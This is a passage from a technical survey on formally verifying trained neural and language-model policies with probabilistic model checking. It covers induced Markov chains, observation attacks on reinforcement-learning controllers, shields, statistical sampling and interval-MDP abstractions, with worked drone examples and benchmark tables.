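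The 2023 report had no speed test for uncertain probabilities because PRISM, which handled interval Markov chains and interval MDPs, was the only tool that took part. Andriushchenko and colleagues listed what was missing: games with uncertain probabilities, uncertain models in which the decision-maker sees only part of the state, and uncertainty sets other than intervals.

Some of these gaps have since closed. Storm now solves interval MDPs too, and the method of Schnitzer and colleagues brings sets with linear constraints to PRISM. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) adds games with interval probabilities to PRISM-games. The paper gives algorithms for concurrent games in which the players are opponents and for those in which each player has its own goal, and tests them on large benchmarks.

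*Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (Calinescu, Getir Yaman and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework that connects previously separate models. It estimates parameters from data and feeds the probability computed from one model into the next. The paper's example is a robot that helps people dress, with separate models for picking up the garment, the neural network that monitors the person, the component that configures this monitoring, and the dressing itself.

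## Checking a trained policy state by state in a finite model

The odds in the drone's table already reflect its network's decisions. If the model has finitely many states, the most direct way to calculate these odds is to run the network on every reachable state to get its action there.

### Building the induced model

Suppose the drone can choose between two actions on approach: the direct route past the obstacle and the detour over open water from the previous section. A program builds the induced model in four steps:

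1. Start a list with the initial state, approach.
2. Take a state off the list, feed the matching observation to the network and read off its action.
3. Record where that action can lead and with what probabilities, and add any new states to the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list is empty.

If the network picks the direct route, the program adds the goal and near-obstacle states, then queries the network for its action in the near-obstacle state. It never adds the states over the water, because this policy never reaches them. A model checker then computes the crash probability from the finished model.

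Some networks output a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ for each action instead of a single choice. The program then averages over the actions:

$$P^{\pi}(s,s') = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s)\,P(s,a)(s').$$

*Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) applies this construction to networks of any size. The method requires discrete states and actions, and a policy that depends only on the current state. A network with memory could act differently on two visits to the same state, so each state of the model would have to include the memory's contents.

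*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents an open-source tool that links the model checker Storm to OpenAI Gym, a common interface for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards). The user describes the environment in the PRISM language, and COOL-MC can use that description both to train a network and to check it. During a check, Storm's model builder calls the network at each new state. If the model does not allow the network's chosen action in that state, COOL-MC substitutes the first available action in alphabetical order. The deployed controller needs the same fallback rule, or the result describes a different policy.

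### Large networks, small models

Many methods for verifying neural networks analyse the arithmetic inside the network, and the computation they require can grow steeply with the number of units. COOL-MC only needs to evaluate the network once per state. A larger network takes longer to evaluate but does not make the induced model larger. The number of reachable states determines both the number of evaluations and the memory that Storm needs. Gross, Jansen and colleagues measured this on a laptop with 8 GB of memory.

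| Environment | States, full MDP | States, induced chain | Building | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| taxi with limited fuel | 8,576 | 252 | 5 s | under 1 s |
| Atari game Crazy Climber | 57,344 | 8,193 | 175 s | under 1 s |
| collision avoidance, 10 × 10 grid | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 3,106 s | 226 s |
| collision avoidance, 11 × 11 grid | 1,885,813 | 1,771,561 | 3,909 s | 314 s |
| collision avoidance, 12 × 12 grid | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | 6,619 s | failed |

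In the collision problem, an agent shares a 10 × 10 grid with two moving obstacles. The three can be placed in exactly a million ways, and the induced chain contains all of them. Fixing the policy removed few states, but it cut the transitions from 119 million to 29 million. Storm had run out of memory on the full MDP but could handle this smaller chain. The taxi's surroundings are much more predictable, so its policy reaches only 3 percent of the states.

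COOL-MC has the policy make every choice in the model. In the earlier PRISM description of the drone, the options are "calm" and "gust", so the network would control the weather. Designers therefore have to give the environment's behaviour fixed probabilities, and the induced model is a Markov chain with no adversary. In principle, the induced model could be an MDP if it were built from a stochastic game by querying the network only in the controller's states and keeping every option in the adversary's states. The case studies below all use Markov chains.

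### Bridges and blood platelets

In *COOL-MC*, a bridge maintenance case study named after the tool, Gross (2026) trained a network with four hidden layers of 512 units to look after three bridges for 20 years. Every year the network picks one of four measures for each bridge, from doing nothing to replacement, within a budget that refills every four years. The full MDP has 156,579 states and 51 million transitions, while the induced chain has 27,856 states and 227,000 transitions. Building and checking the chain took 51 seconds.

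Under the network's policy, the probability that a bridge fails within the 20 years is 3.55 percent. Solving the full MDP showed that the best policy reduces this to zero. The network has only about a one-in-a-million chance of using up its budget, so an empty budget does not explain the failures. Gross also changed the network's input so that it always showed one of the last four years. The failure probability rose to 7.5 percent, which suggests that the network has learned to neglect bridges when any collapse would come after the training episode ends. The deterioration probabilities are mostly invented, so these results are more useful for finding faults in the network than for estimating the risk to a real bridge.

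The second case study, also titled *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026), concerns a blood bank that orders platelets, which expire after about five days. The full MDP has 1,684,220 states, of which the trained policy reaches 5,209 within 200 steps, or 100 days. Under this policy, the bank has a 2.9 percent probability of running out of platelets in that time, compared with about $3 \times 10^{-10}$ under the best possible policy. About half of the trained policy's shortages come without warning, because stock is at five units or more until a single day's demand uses it all up.

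Both studies model everything outside the controller as random. Bridges decay with fixed probabilities, and daily demand for platelets follows a Poisson distribution cut off at 20 units. The 2.9 percent figure therefore accounts for an accident that doubles demand for a week only if such weeks are as rare as the distribution implies. Letting an adversary pick each day's demand from a range would account for them, but would give a more pessimistic figure.

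Both full models were small enough to solve exactly, and the exact solution was far better than the network. The hospital model in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) is also small enough for PRISM or Storm to check directly. The method is more useful when the full MDP does not fit in memory but the induced chain does, as with the 10 × 10 collision grid.

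### Language models as policies

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, replaced the trained network with a language model. For each state, their program writes a prompt describing the task and the state, then extracts an action from the model's reply. They tested five small open models on three tasks. One task was a frozen lake, a 4 × 4 grid with four holes. A move on the lake goes in the intended direction only a third of the time.

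| Policy | Probability of falling in | States reached | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.98 | 17 | 15,276 s |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.97 | 17 | 13 s |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 0.96 | 17 | 14 s |
| Gemma 3n | 0.96 | 17 | 3 s |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0 | 4 | 0.5 s |
| network trained by reinforcement learning | 0.18 | 14 | under 1 s |

Mistral looks perfectly safe, but it avoids falling in because it reaches only four states, and it never gets to the goal, which is six moves from the start. A safety requirement therefore needs to be paired with a requirement that the controller does its job.

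The running times qualify the claim that the size of the network matters little. DeepSeek-R1 was the smallest of the five networks, but it took about 15 minutes per state because it writes out its reasoning at length. On a simplified stock market, Llama took about one second for each of 691 states. At that rate, building a chain with a million states would take more than eleven days, and at DeepSeek-R1's rate it would take about 28 years.

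The program fixed the random seeds, so each language model always gave the same reply to the same prompt. The result therefore applies to only one combination of model, seed, prompt and parser. A deployed assistant that samples its replies follows a different policy. Checking that policy requires the probability of each action, which the software that ran the models did not provide. The models also received only the current state, whereas language models usually act on a long conversation. Here too the induced model was a Markov chain, with no adversary trying to mislead the language model.

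Language models can also write a policy instead of acting as one. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) gave two much stronger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, the PRISM description of a task and asked them to write down every weight of a small neural network. This is possible because a few units can express an exact rule. With $\mathrm{relu}(z) = \max(0,z)$ and a whole-number fuel level $f$, the expression

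$$\mathrm{relu}(f-2) - \mathrm{relu}(f-3)$$

is 1 if the fuel level is at least 3 and 0 otherwise. Further units combine such tests into rules like "if fuel is low and the taxi is at the station, refuel".

In all 18 runs on three tasks, the first network the language model produced achieved the best possible probability of success. The largest finite model had 16,496 states, and the networks had at most two hidden layers of 32 units. The language model's most common error was miscounting, which gave the network the wrong shape in 40 of 95 answers, usually because a matrix had a row too many or too few. An automatic check caught these errors before Storm ran.

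The study also shows why comparing a network's actions with the best ones is a poor test of safety. One taxi had to complete two jobs without carrying a passenger on less than four units of fuel. After a round of corrections, its network chose a best action in 98.4 percent of states but met the requirement with probability 0. Another network chose a best action in only 39 percent of states but succeeded with probability 1 on a simpler task. Its mistakes were in states where they did no harm, whereas a single mistake on a route the taxi always takes is enough to make every run fail.

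Gross then took six networks that completed two jobs with certainty and tested them on a version of the task with three jobs. Four completed all three jobs with certainty and two never did. The faults in those two networks were in states that the two-job model does not contain, so no check of that model could have found them.

*Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross, 2025) checks policies that run on quantum circuits. It includes the hardware's noise in the action probabilities, which again gives a Markov chain. The noise on real hardware is not fully known, so Gross calls the model an idealised approximation in that case. Intervals around the noise rates would be a natural way to represent that uncertainty.

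### An attacker who alters the observation

An attacker who tampers with a sensor makes the problem adversarial again, even if everything else is random. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) introduced an MDP in which the attacker alters the network's observation but not the true state. The attacker can therefore affect the drone only by making the network take an action it would have taken in a slightly different situation.

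Gross, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking*, turn this into a problem that Storm can solve. In each reachable state, their program queries the network on the true observation and on every altered version within a limit $\varepsilon$, and collects the resulting actions:

$$\Omega(s) = \{\, \pi(o) \;:\; o \text{ differs from } s \text{ by at most } \varepsilon \,\}.$$

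The adversary can choose any action in $\Omega(s)$. If any reachable state has two or more such actions, the induced model is again an MDP, and its worst-case probability accounts for every attack within the limit.

Suppose the air is always calm and the drone's wind sensor reads 4. The network takes the direct route for readings below 5 and the detour otherwise. An attacker who can change the reading by 1 can therefore trigger either action. The detour crashes with probability 0.12, so the equations become

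$$x = \max(0.1\,y,\;\; 0.12), \qquad y = 0.8\,x + 0.2.$$

The attacker sends the drone on the detour, which raises the crash probability from about 0.022 to 0.12. If the sensor read 3, no permitted change would alter the action, and the probability would stay at 0.022.

Gross, Simão and colleagues compared this worst case with two attack methods. One is a standard attack that uses the network's gradients to alter all readings, and the other alters only the reading that contributes most to a particular failure. Without an attack, the probability of each failure below was zero.

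| Altered reading | Failure | Standard attack | Targeted attack | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| taxi's fuel level, by up to 2 | runs out with a passenger on board | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| taxi's "done" signal, by 1 | drives on without finishing its second job | 0 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| selling price of a stock, by 1 | bankruptcy | 0 | 0.08 | 0.81 |

A tester using only the standard attack would have found no problem in any of these cases. The worst-case calculations took 9 to 25 seconds. Retraining the taxi's network against the targeted attack on the "done" signal removed that weakness, but the same attack on any other reading then had the largest possible effect.

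COOL-MC uses the same construction for imprecise sensors. If a fuel gauge gives the same reading for levels 8, 9 and 10, the model allows every action the network would take at any of those levels, and Storm computes the best and worst cases.

Trying every altered observation is practical for one or two readings. If ten readings can each be off by 1 in either direction, there are $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ versions to try in every state, and a camera image has far too many to try. The next section covers methods that avoid listing the versions by bounding a network's outputs over a whole range of inputs. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) uses the term "step-wise" for checks of a single decision that ignore everything afterwards. A step-wise check could show that the drone's action can change, but finding that this raises the crash probability to 0.12 requires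 the model of the whole flight.

### When the model is too large to build

Statistical model checking simulates many runs and counts the failures, so it never has to store the state space. If each run of a Markov chain fails with probability $p$, then $N$ independent runs all succeed with probability $(1-p)^N$. This falls to 5 percent when $p$ is about $3/N$, so $N$ runs without a failure show, with 95 percent confidence, only that $p$ is below about $3/N$. Showing that a drone crashes less than once in a million flights takes about three million simulated flights without a crash.

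With an adversary, the simulator also needs a rule for the adversary's choices. If it chose the drone's wind at random, simulating more flights would bring the estimate closer to 0.104, well below the worst case of 0.25.

A better approach is to sample whole adversaries, as D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025) describe in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling*. Storing an adversary as a table would take an entry for every state, so the simulator stores only a 32-bit number. Whenever it reaches a state with several options, it feeds that number and the state into a hash function and uses the seemingly random output to select an option. The same number always gives the same choice in the same state, so each number represents one memoryless adversary. The simulator tests many numbers and keeps the one that produces the most harmful adversary.

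The result is still only a lower bound on the worst case, because the sample may miss a more harmful adversary. A model with thirty states and two options in each has about a billion memoryless adversaries. If only one of them is dangerous, a sample of 10,000 has about a one in 100,000 chance of including it. D'Argenio and colleagues point out that an upper bound would require knowing how likely a sample is to include an optimal adversary, and that finding this out is essentially as hard as the original problem.

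Their experiments used sampling to find good controllers that balance several goals, which raises the same difficulty. On a model with an estimated 2.7 billion states, sampling took 3 to 11 seconds, while exhaustive tools ran for more than an hour. In some small models, the sampled strategies came within a few percent of the best possible trade-offs, but in a model with 41 million states, the best trade-offs were 43 to 117 times better. Sampling is therefore useful for finding a dangerous adversary, but a search that finds none is weak evidence that none exists.

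Predicate abstraction, by contrast, can prove safety without visiting every state. A predicate is a yes-or-no question about a state, such as "is the battery below 20 percent?" or "is the obstacle within five metres?" States with the same answers form a group, so two predicates give at most four groups. The abstract model has a transition from one group to another if the policy takes some state in the first to some state in the second. If no path through the groups leads to a crash, no real flight crashes either. A path through the groups can lead to a crash even when no real flight does, because it may combine moves from different states that no single flight could make in a row.

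*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes how Vinzent and colleagues applied this to neural policies in planning problems with nondeterministic actions. Their method could handle more problems than listing every state, and it did better than an abstraction that ignored the policy. However, users have to supply the predicates by hand, and most of the optimisations work only for ReLU networks. The check also gives only a yes or no answer, not a probability. To bound a crash probability using groups of states, the model must also let the adversary choose which state in a group is the real one.

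### Checking a filter instead of the network

A shield is a program that sits between a controller and the world and replaces unsafe actions with safe ones. Engineers can prove the shield correct for every possible controller, so retraining the controller doesn't invalidate the proof.

To build a classical shield, a model checker first finds the states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. In each of these safe states, the shield allows only actions whose every possible outcome is a safe state. If the system starts in a safe state, it can never leave the safe set, whatever the network does. This guarantee depends only on which transitions are possible, so it holds even if the model's probabilities are wrong, as long as the model omits no real transition. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) adds that such a shield never interferes with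 a policy that already satisfies the requirement.

The drone has no safe states in this sense, since every route carries some risk. A probabilistic shield instead allows a limited risk. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows an action if the system can then still avoid failure over a fixed number of steps with probability at least $1-\theta$. PRISM computes these probabilities. If no action meets this threshold, the shield allows those that are nearly as safe as the safest one.

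Such a shield evaluates each action as if the controller will behave as safely as possible afterwards, so its guarantee can fail when the controller doesn't. Suppose a drone inspects a mast. Each close pass causes a crash with probability 0.05, and staying away is safe. With $\theta = 0.1$, the shield allows a close pass every time, because the drone could stay away from then on. If the network attempts twenty passes, the drone crashes with probability $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64 percent. A shield that counts the passes and stops the drone after two would keep the risk below 10 percent.

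Counting does not solve every case, because no shield can both guarantee a probabilistic limit and leave every acceptable policy unchanged. Heck and colleagues prove this with an example of the following form. Chance sends a drone to the left or right of a tower with equal probability. Each side has a safe path and a shortcut that always ends in a crash, and the limit on the crash probability is one half. A network that takes the shortcut on only one side crashes with probability one half, which is within the limit. A shield that never interferes with an acceptable policy must therefore allow both shortcuts, but then it also allows a network that takes the shortcut on either side and always crashes.

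A safe shield must fix which actions it allows, for instance by allowing the left shortcut and blocking the right one. Heck and colleagues build such shields step by step, from logs or while the system is running, and keep them safe at every stage. In their experiments, these shields blocked much less than the other safe ones, but they needed large sets of recorded histories and actions to do so.

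Computing a shield also requires a larger model than the induced one, because the network could do anything and the model checker has to consider every state that any policy might reach. For the blood bank, this is up to 1.7 million states instead of about 5,000. If the environment has choices as well, computing the shield means solving a stochastic game. With adversarial wind, the direct route has a worst-case crash probability of 0.224 even if the drone takes the detour whenever it gets back to approach, so a shield with a limit of 0.15 would allow only the detour.

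Another option is to check the switch between a learned controller and a backup. In a paper on fault-tolerant design for real-time systems, Su, Robinson and colleagues (2026) study a car whose neural controller sometimes receives its data late. If the delay exceeds a set time, a simpler rule-based controller takes over. They model the switch as an MDP whose open choices are design decisions, such as how long to wait before switching. They then compute settings that first guarantee the safety requirements and then balance performance goals.

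A probabilistic shield can fail if its probabilities are wrong. In the experiments of *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), shields built from the most likely estimates failed to keep the risk within the limit. Shields built for the worst case within probability intervals succeeded, but were overcautious when data was scarce. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that if the intervals contain the true MDP with probability at least $1-\delta$, then with at least that probability the shield allows only actions that are safe enough in the true MDP. The shield also needs the true state as input. An attacker who alters a wind reading used by both the network and the shield can make the shield allow the wrong route.

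## Neural controllers in continuous spaces: cutting the space into cells

A real drone's position and speed vary continuously, so no program can query its network in every state. A program can instead cut the space into finitely many cells, usually boxes, and prove bounds that hold at every point of a cell. It first bounds the network's output over each cell, then the probability of moving from each cell to every other. This gives an interval MDP with one state per cell, and robust value iteration then bounds its worst-case crash probability. Researchers had used interval models for continuous systems for years before *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) applied them to trained networks that choose their actions at random.

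For a small example, suppose a drone flies along a wall. Let $x$ be how far it has drifted from its planned line towards the wall, in metres. The wall is at $x = 2$, and on the other side there is only open air. At each step the position changes to

$$x' = x + u(x) + d + w.$$

Here $u(x)$ is the network's steering, $d$ is a push from the wind that the adversary picks between −0.1 and 0.1, and $w$ is turbulence, which is random and uniform between −2 and 2. The network has two hidden units:

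$$u(x) = -\mathrm{relu}(x) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{relu}(x-1).$$

We cut the line into the cells $x<0$, $[0,1)$ and $[1,2)$, and count $x \ge 2$ as a crash. The interesting cell is $[1,2)$, which is next to the wall.

### Bounding the network over a cell

Interval bound propagation replaces each number in the network with a range. For $x$ between 1 and 2, the first unit lies between 1 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the output lies between $-2 + 0$ and $-1 + 0.5$. The method is fast and always sound. But the output could reach −2 only if the first unit were 2 and the second were 0, which would require $x$ to be both 2 and 1.

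Linear bound propagation keeps a formula in $x$ instead of a range. Both units are active throughout this cell, so the output is exactly $-0.5x - 0.5$, which lies between −1.5 and −1. Adding the drone's position gives $x + u(x) = 0.5x - 0.5$, which lies between 0 and 0.5. The ranges from interval propagation only bound this sum between −1 and 1.5, a range five times as wide.

A unit whose input changes sign inside the cell is harder to bound, because its output is no longer a straight line. If the input $z$ runs from −1 to 1, $\mathrm{relu}(z)$ lies between the lines $\alpha z$ and $(z+1)/2$ for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The upper line is too high by 0.5 at $z = 0$, and such errors build up from layer to layer.

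Branch and bound reduces the error by splitting the problem. The verifier either cuts the cell in two or treats $z \ge 0$ and $z < 0$ as separate cases, since the unit is exactly linear in each. It repeats this until the bounds are tight enough to settle the question. The widely used tool α,β-CROWN combines both ideas. The α refers to slopes like the one above, which the tool tunes to get the best bound, and the β refers to multipliers that include the split conditions in the calculation.

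Each unit that changes sign can double the number of cases, and the underlying problem is NP-hard. Bacci and Parker used mixed-integer linear programming, an exact method that gives every unit a yes-or-no variable for whether it is active. A general-purpose solver then does the search.

### Bounding where the drone goes next

Noise can send a system from the same cell, under the same command, into several cells, as *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) points out. We therefore need a range of probabilities for each next cell. After steering and wind, the drone in our example is at some point $c$ between −0.1 and 0.6. Turbulence then moves it to a random point in the four metres from $c-2$ to $c+2$, with every point equally likely. If $c$ is positive, $c$ metres of that stretch lie beyond the wall, so the drone crashes with probability $c/4$. Otherwise it cannot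 crash, so the crash probability ranges from 0 to 0.15. We calculate the ranges for the other cells in the same way.

| Next cell, starting from $[1,2)$ | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| crash | 0 | 0.15 |
| $[1,2)$ | 0.225 | 0.25 |
| $[0,1)$ | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| $x<0$ | 0.35 | 0.525 |

For noise with a less convenient shape, *Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) describes a method that requires only the set of points the system can reach. It cuts the noise into parts with known probabilities and computes, for each part, the set of points the system can reach from the starting cell. The lower bound on the probability of moving to a target cell is the total probability of the parts whose reachable set lies entirely inside that cell, and the upper bound is the total probability of the parts whose reachable set touches it.

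To avoid underestimating the risk of a crash, the analysis also has to count any cell that even partly overlaps an obstacle as a crash, along with everything outside the grid.

Robust value iteration does the rest. From $[1,2)$ the drone crashes in one step with probability at most 0.15. From the other two cells the figure is at most 0.025, because there the wind can bring $c$ up to 0.1. A second round gives

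$$0.15 + 0.25 \times 0.15 + 0.25 \times 0.025 + 0.35 \times 0.025 = 0.2025.$$

So a drone that starts anywhere in the cell crashes within two steps with probability at most 0.2025. Such a bound needs a time limit because, in the worst wind, turbulence will eventually push this drone into the wall.

### Which of the adversary's choices are real

The adversary in this model picks the wind, the drone's position inside the cell and, if the bounds on the network are loose, an output that the network never produces. These three choices have very different effects on the crash probability for a single step.

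| What the adversary picks | Highest crash probability in one step |
|---|---|
| nothing ($x = 1.5$, no wind) | 0.0625 |
| the wind, with $x = 1.5$ | 0.0875 |
| the wind and the position in $[1,2)$ | 0.15 |
| the wind, the position and any output within the interval bounds | 0.4 |

Of the three sources of uncertainty, only the wind is real. The actual drone is at one particular point, where its network gives one particular output. The interval MDP nevertheless models all three as moves of the same opponent, so the final number doesn't show how much of the danger is real. More computation, through smaller cells or more branching, can shrink the other two effects but not the effect of the wind.

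Letting the adversary choose the drone's position within a cell loosens the bound more over several steps, because the adversary chooses again at each step. If the drone starts right beside the wall, the worst point of the cell, its exact probability of crashing within two steps in the worst wind is 0.178, while the cells gave a bound of 0.2025. When turbulence puts the drone back into $[1,2)$, it is on average half a metre from the left edge. The interval MDP records only the cell, so the adversary can place the drone back beside the wall. Cutting $[1,2)$ in half lowers the bound to about 0.195.

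If the controller is fixed and the environment contains only chance, the true probability from each state is a single number, so any gap between the upper and lower bounds must come from the method. Gracia and Lahijanian tested a fixed controller for a four-room heating system. Their interval MDP gave average bounds of 0.857 and 1 on the probability of success over 100 starting cells, while simulation gave 1.000, so the method caused nearly the whole gap. With a real adversary, part of the gap would come from the adversary. Simulating the drone with one particular wind strategy helps separate the two sources, because it estimates a lower limit on the true worst case, and if that estimate is close to the bound, the danger is real.

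Learning the model from data adds another choice that the real system doesn't have. Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, observe where individual points of a cell end up, but need a bound for all its points. They assume a known Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the next state can change per unit change in the current state. They draw a box around each observed successor, large enough to contain the successor of every other point in the cell under the same noise. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that this enlargement can add transitions that never occur in the data.

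### A cell on the decision boundary

The network above changes its output gradually. Many policies instead choose from a short list of actions and switch abruptly between them. Suppose another network either holds its course or steers 1.5 metres away from the wall, switching from holding to steering at $x = 1.4$. The cell $[1,2)$ then contains some points where the network holds its course and others where it steers away.

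The most dangerous real case is a drone just short of 1.4 that holds its course. The wind can take it to 1.5, so it crashes with probability 0.375. If the verifier bounds the action and the position separately, the adversary can combine the action "hold" with a position right beside the wall. That gives a crash probability of 0.525, although the network always steers away there. Cutting the cell at 1.4 rules out this combination and gives a bound of 0.375 for the left part and 0.15 for the right.

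In one dimension, the boundary between two actions is a point, so one cut separates them. In more dimensions it is a surface, often curved, and boxes can't follow it exactly. A grid with 50 cells per axis in four dimensions has 6.25 million cells, and even a flat boundary that lies within a single layer of cells passes through 125,000 of them. Smaller cells reduce the total volume of the cells that contain both actions, but increase their number.

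When a policy chooses at random, the probability of an action changes gradually across a boundary and may rise from nearly 0 to nearly 1 within one cell. Bacci and Parker split cells until no action's probability varies by more than a set amount within any cell. To save time, their program first samples 1,000 points in a cell and runs the slow exact calculation only if the probabilities at those points vary too little to justify a split.

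They tested this on a network with two hidden layers of 64 units that controls a car's distance from the car in front, and calculated an upper bound on the probability of a collision within seven steps. When the probabilities could vary by up to 0.5 within a cell, the bound was 0.17, and the calculation took 64 minutes with 8,395 abstract states. Lowering the limit to 0.33 reduced the bound to 0.040, but took 176 minutes and 24,184 states. The network was the same in both cases, so at least three quarters of the first bound came from the method's approximation.

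The shape of the cells matters too. In another test, a network with two layers of 32 units had to keep a ball bouncing for 20 steps. The upper bound on the probability of failure was 0.63 with rectangular cells and 0 with octagons, in about the same time. The policy was safe, but the rectangles had grown until they overlapped the unsafe region, partly because the program saved work by merging new cells into older ones that contained them. Without merging, rectangles gave a bound of 0.006 but took three times as long.

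### One decision or a whole flight

Bounding a network over one cell is useful on its own, and the tools for it are far more mature than those for the whole calculation. All but one of the formal methods that Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini list in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* check only single decisions (step-wise). The exception, from control theory, follows the policy and its environment over time (multi-step).

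A step-wise check can guarantee little about safety, as the drone beside the wall shows. Linear bounds prove that the first network steers at least one metre away from the wall everywhere in $[1,2)$, yet a drone with this network can still crash within two steps with probability 0.178. The check misses this risk because it includes neither the turbulence nor the wind.

Step-wise checks have a common file format, an annual competition and shared test problems, such as the aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS Xu. On policies for standard control tasks, tools based on bound propagation scaled better than exact solvers as the number of properties grew. Some tools map all the inputs that lead to an unsafe action. Computing an exact map for a small collision avoidance network took 6,352 seconds. An approximate method covered 90.5 percent of the unsafe inputs in 0.3 seconds, with an error of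 0.06 percent.

Multi-step checks have no standard benchmarks, so the results in this section are hard to compare. Marzari and colleagues attribute the lack of benchmarks to the difficulty of modelling dynamics, uncertainty and requirements over time. Even without probabilities, a verifier that tracks the set of states a drone can reach has to enlarge that set a little at every step, so its answer becomes less useful as the flight gets longer.

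Some policies are difficult at both levels. For a network with memory, the cells would also have to cover the memory's contents, including many combinations of memory and position that never occur in practice. Transformers, the networks behind language models, process long histories through operations that are not piecewise linear, and the survey lists transformers as an open problem.

### Tighter models than intervals

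Intervals lose information even when every bound is as tight as possible. Gracia and Lahijanian illustrate this with noise that has five equally likely parts. From one cell, the first part leads to cell 1 or 2, the second to cell 2 or 3, and so on up to the fifth, which leads to cell 5 or 6. No part is certain to lead to any particular cell, so every lower bound is 0. The upper bounds are 1/5 for cells 1 and 6 and 2/5 for the others.

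Suppose cells 1, 2 and 3 are crashes. The interval model lets the adversary give them probabilities of 1/5, 2/5 and 2/5, which makes a crash certain. But the fourth and fifth parts of the noise can't lead to any of these cells, so the true crash probability is at most 3/5.

Gracia and Lahijanian fix this by keeping the noise and the adversary's choice apart. In their set-valued MDP, chance first picks a part of the noise, and the adversary then picks a cell from those that this part can reach. If part $i$ has probability $p_i$ and can reach the cells in $A_i$, the worst case is

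$$\sum_i p_i \max_{s' \in A_i} V(s').$$

This gives 3/5 in the example and requires no sorting or linear program. The permitted distributions are those given by Goy and Petrişan's weak distributive law when the set $A_i$ arises with probability $p_i$, so the algorithm is a practical use of the algebra from the section on powerdomains. Gracia and Lahijanian prove that, for the same cells and the same parts of the noise, the result is never looser than that of an interval MDP, even one with extra bounds on groups of cells.

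For the four heated rooms, with 20,737 cells, the average gap between the upper and lower bounds fell from 0.150 to 0.021, but the model grew from 0.20 to 0.54 GB and the solving time rose from 1.1 to 6.8 minutes. For a vehicle with three state variables and 27,001 cells, the gap fell only from 0.497 to 0.260, so the method could not make up for the coarse cells.

Another improvement applies when the noise is independent across axes, or is a mixture of such cases. For these systems, Mathiesen, Haesaert and Laurenti (2024), in *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions*, store one set of intervals per axis instead of one interval per target cell, and the adversary has to choose a distribution for each axis. This avoids the false correlations that multiplying the bounds first would introduce. On systems with six and seven dimensions, where existing tools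 returned trivial bounds, their method found controllers that succeed with probability above 0.95.

### How many cells a computer can hold

With $\kappa$ cells along each of $n$ axes there are $\kappa^n$ cells, and an ordinary interval MDP may need two bounds for every pair of cells and every action. Nazeri and colleagues compare this with storing intervals per axis:

$$2\,\kappa^{2n} \quad\text{against}\quad 2n\,\kappa^{n+1} \quad\text{numbers per action.}$$

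For 50 cells per axis in four dimensions, the first figure is about 78 trillion numbers, or 625 terabytes at eight bytes each, and the second is 2.5 billion, or 20 gigabytes. Tools leave out transitions with probability 0, which saves a lot of memory if the noise is weak. *IntervalMDP.jl* (Mathiesen, Lahijanian and Laurenti, 2024) includes among its benchmarks a 3,840-cell model of a pole balanced on a cart. The model has 0.6 million transitions when the noise is weak and 8.6 million when the noise is ten times as strong.

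The software package IntervalMDP.jl runs robust value iteration on a graphics card. Its largest test model had 42,634 states and 48 million transitions. Two hundred rounds took 30 seconds on an inexpensive card, 372 seconds on the same computer's main processor and 1,235 seconds with PRISM. Faster solving would help less in Bacci and Parker's experiments, where building the model took most of the time because the verifier has to analyse the network for every cell. If each analysis took a hundredth of a second, 6.25 million cells would need more than 17 hours.

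The largest model that Nazeri and colleagues built describes a robot moving on a plane, with two coordinates for position and two for velocity. Dividing each axis into 30 intervals gives 810,000 cells. The ordinary interval MDP would have taken 80 GB and did not fit on their laptop, while the version with intervals per axis took 3.4 GB. Building this version took 2.3 hours with 25,000 samples for every pair of cell and action, about 180 billion in all. The resulting controller reaches its goal with a guaranteed probability of 0.868, compared with 0.50 when they used 1,000 samples per pair.

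The program computed that controller, a table with one action per cell, together with the guarantee. The six- and seven-dimensional results also concern controllers that the method designed, so they show only what the second and third steps can handle. Verifying a trained network would also require the first step. The networks that Bacci and Parker verified had at most 128 hidden units, and their three-hour limit allowed between 6 and 20 time steps. The newer results are therefore not evidence that a large trained network in seven dimensions can be verified.

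Storing transitions efficiently also leaves the number of cells unchanged. Twenty cells per axis in ten dimensions make about 10 trillion cells, and storing one eight-byte value for each would take 82 terabytes. Even a rigid drone needs twelve dimensions to describe its position, orientation and their rates of change. Supermartingale certificates do without a list of cells and their transitions. Another option is to compress the table of values. *Efficient control of multi-agent robust MDPs through tensor trees* (2026) considers eight agents with a thousand states each, which have $10^{24}$ joint states. If the table of values is a sum of $R$ products, each with one factor per agent, $8{,}000\,R$ numbers are enough to store it. This saves a lot of storage when $R$ is small, but agents that have to avoid one another may need a large $R$, because the danger to each depends on where all the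 others are.

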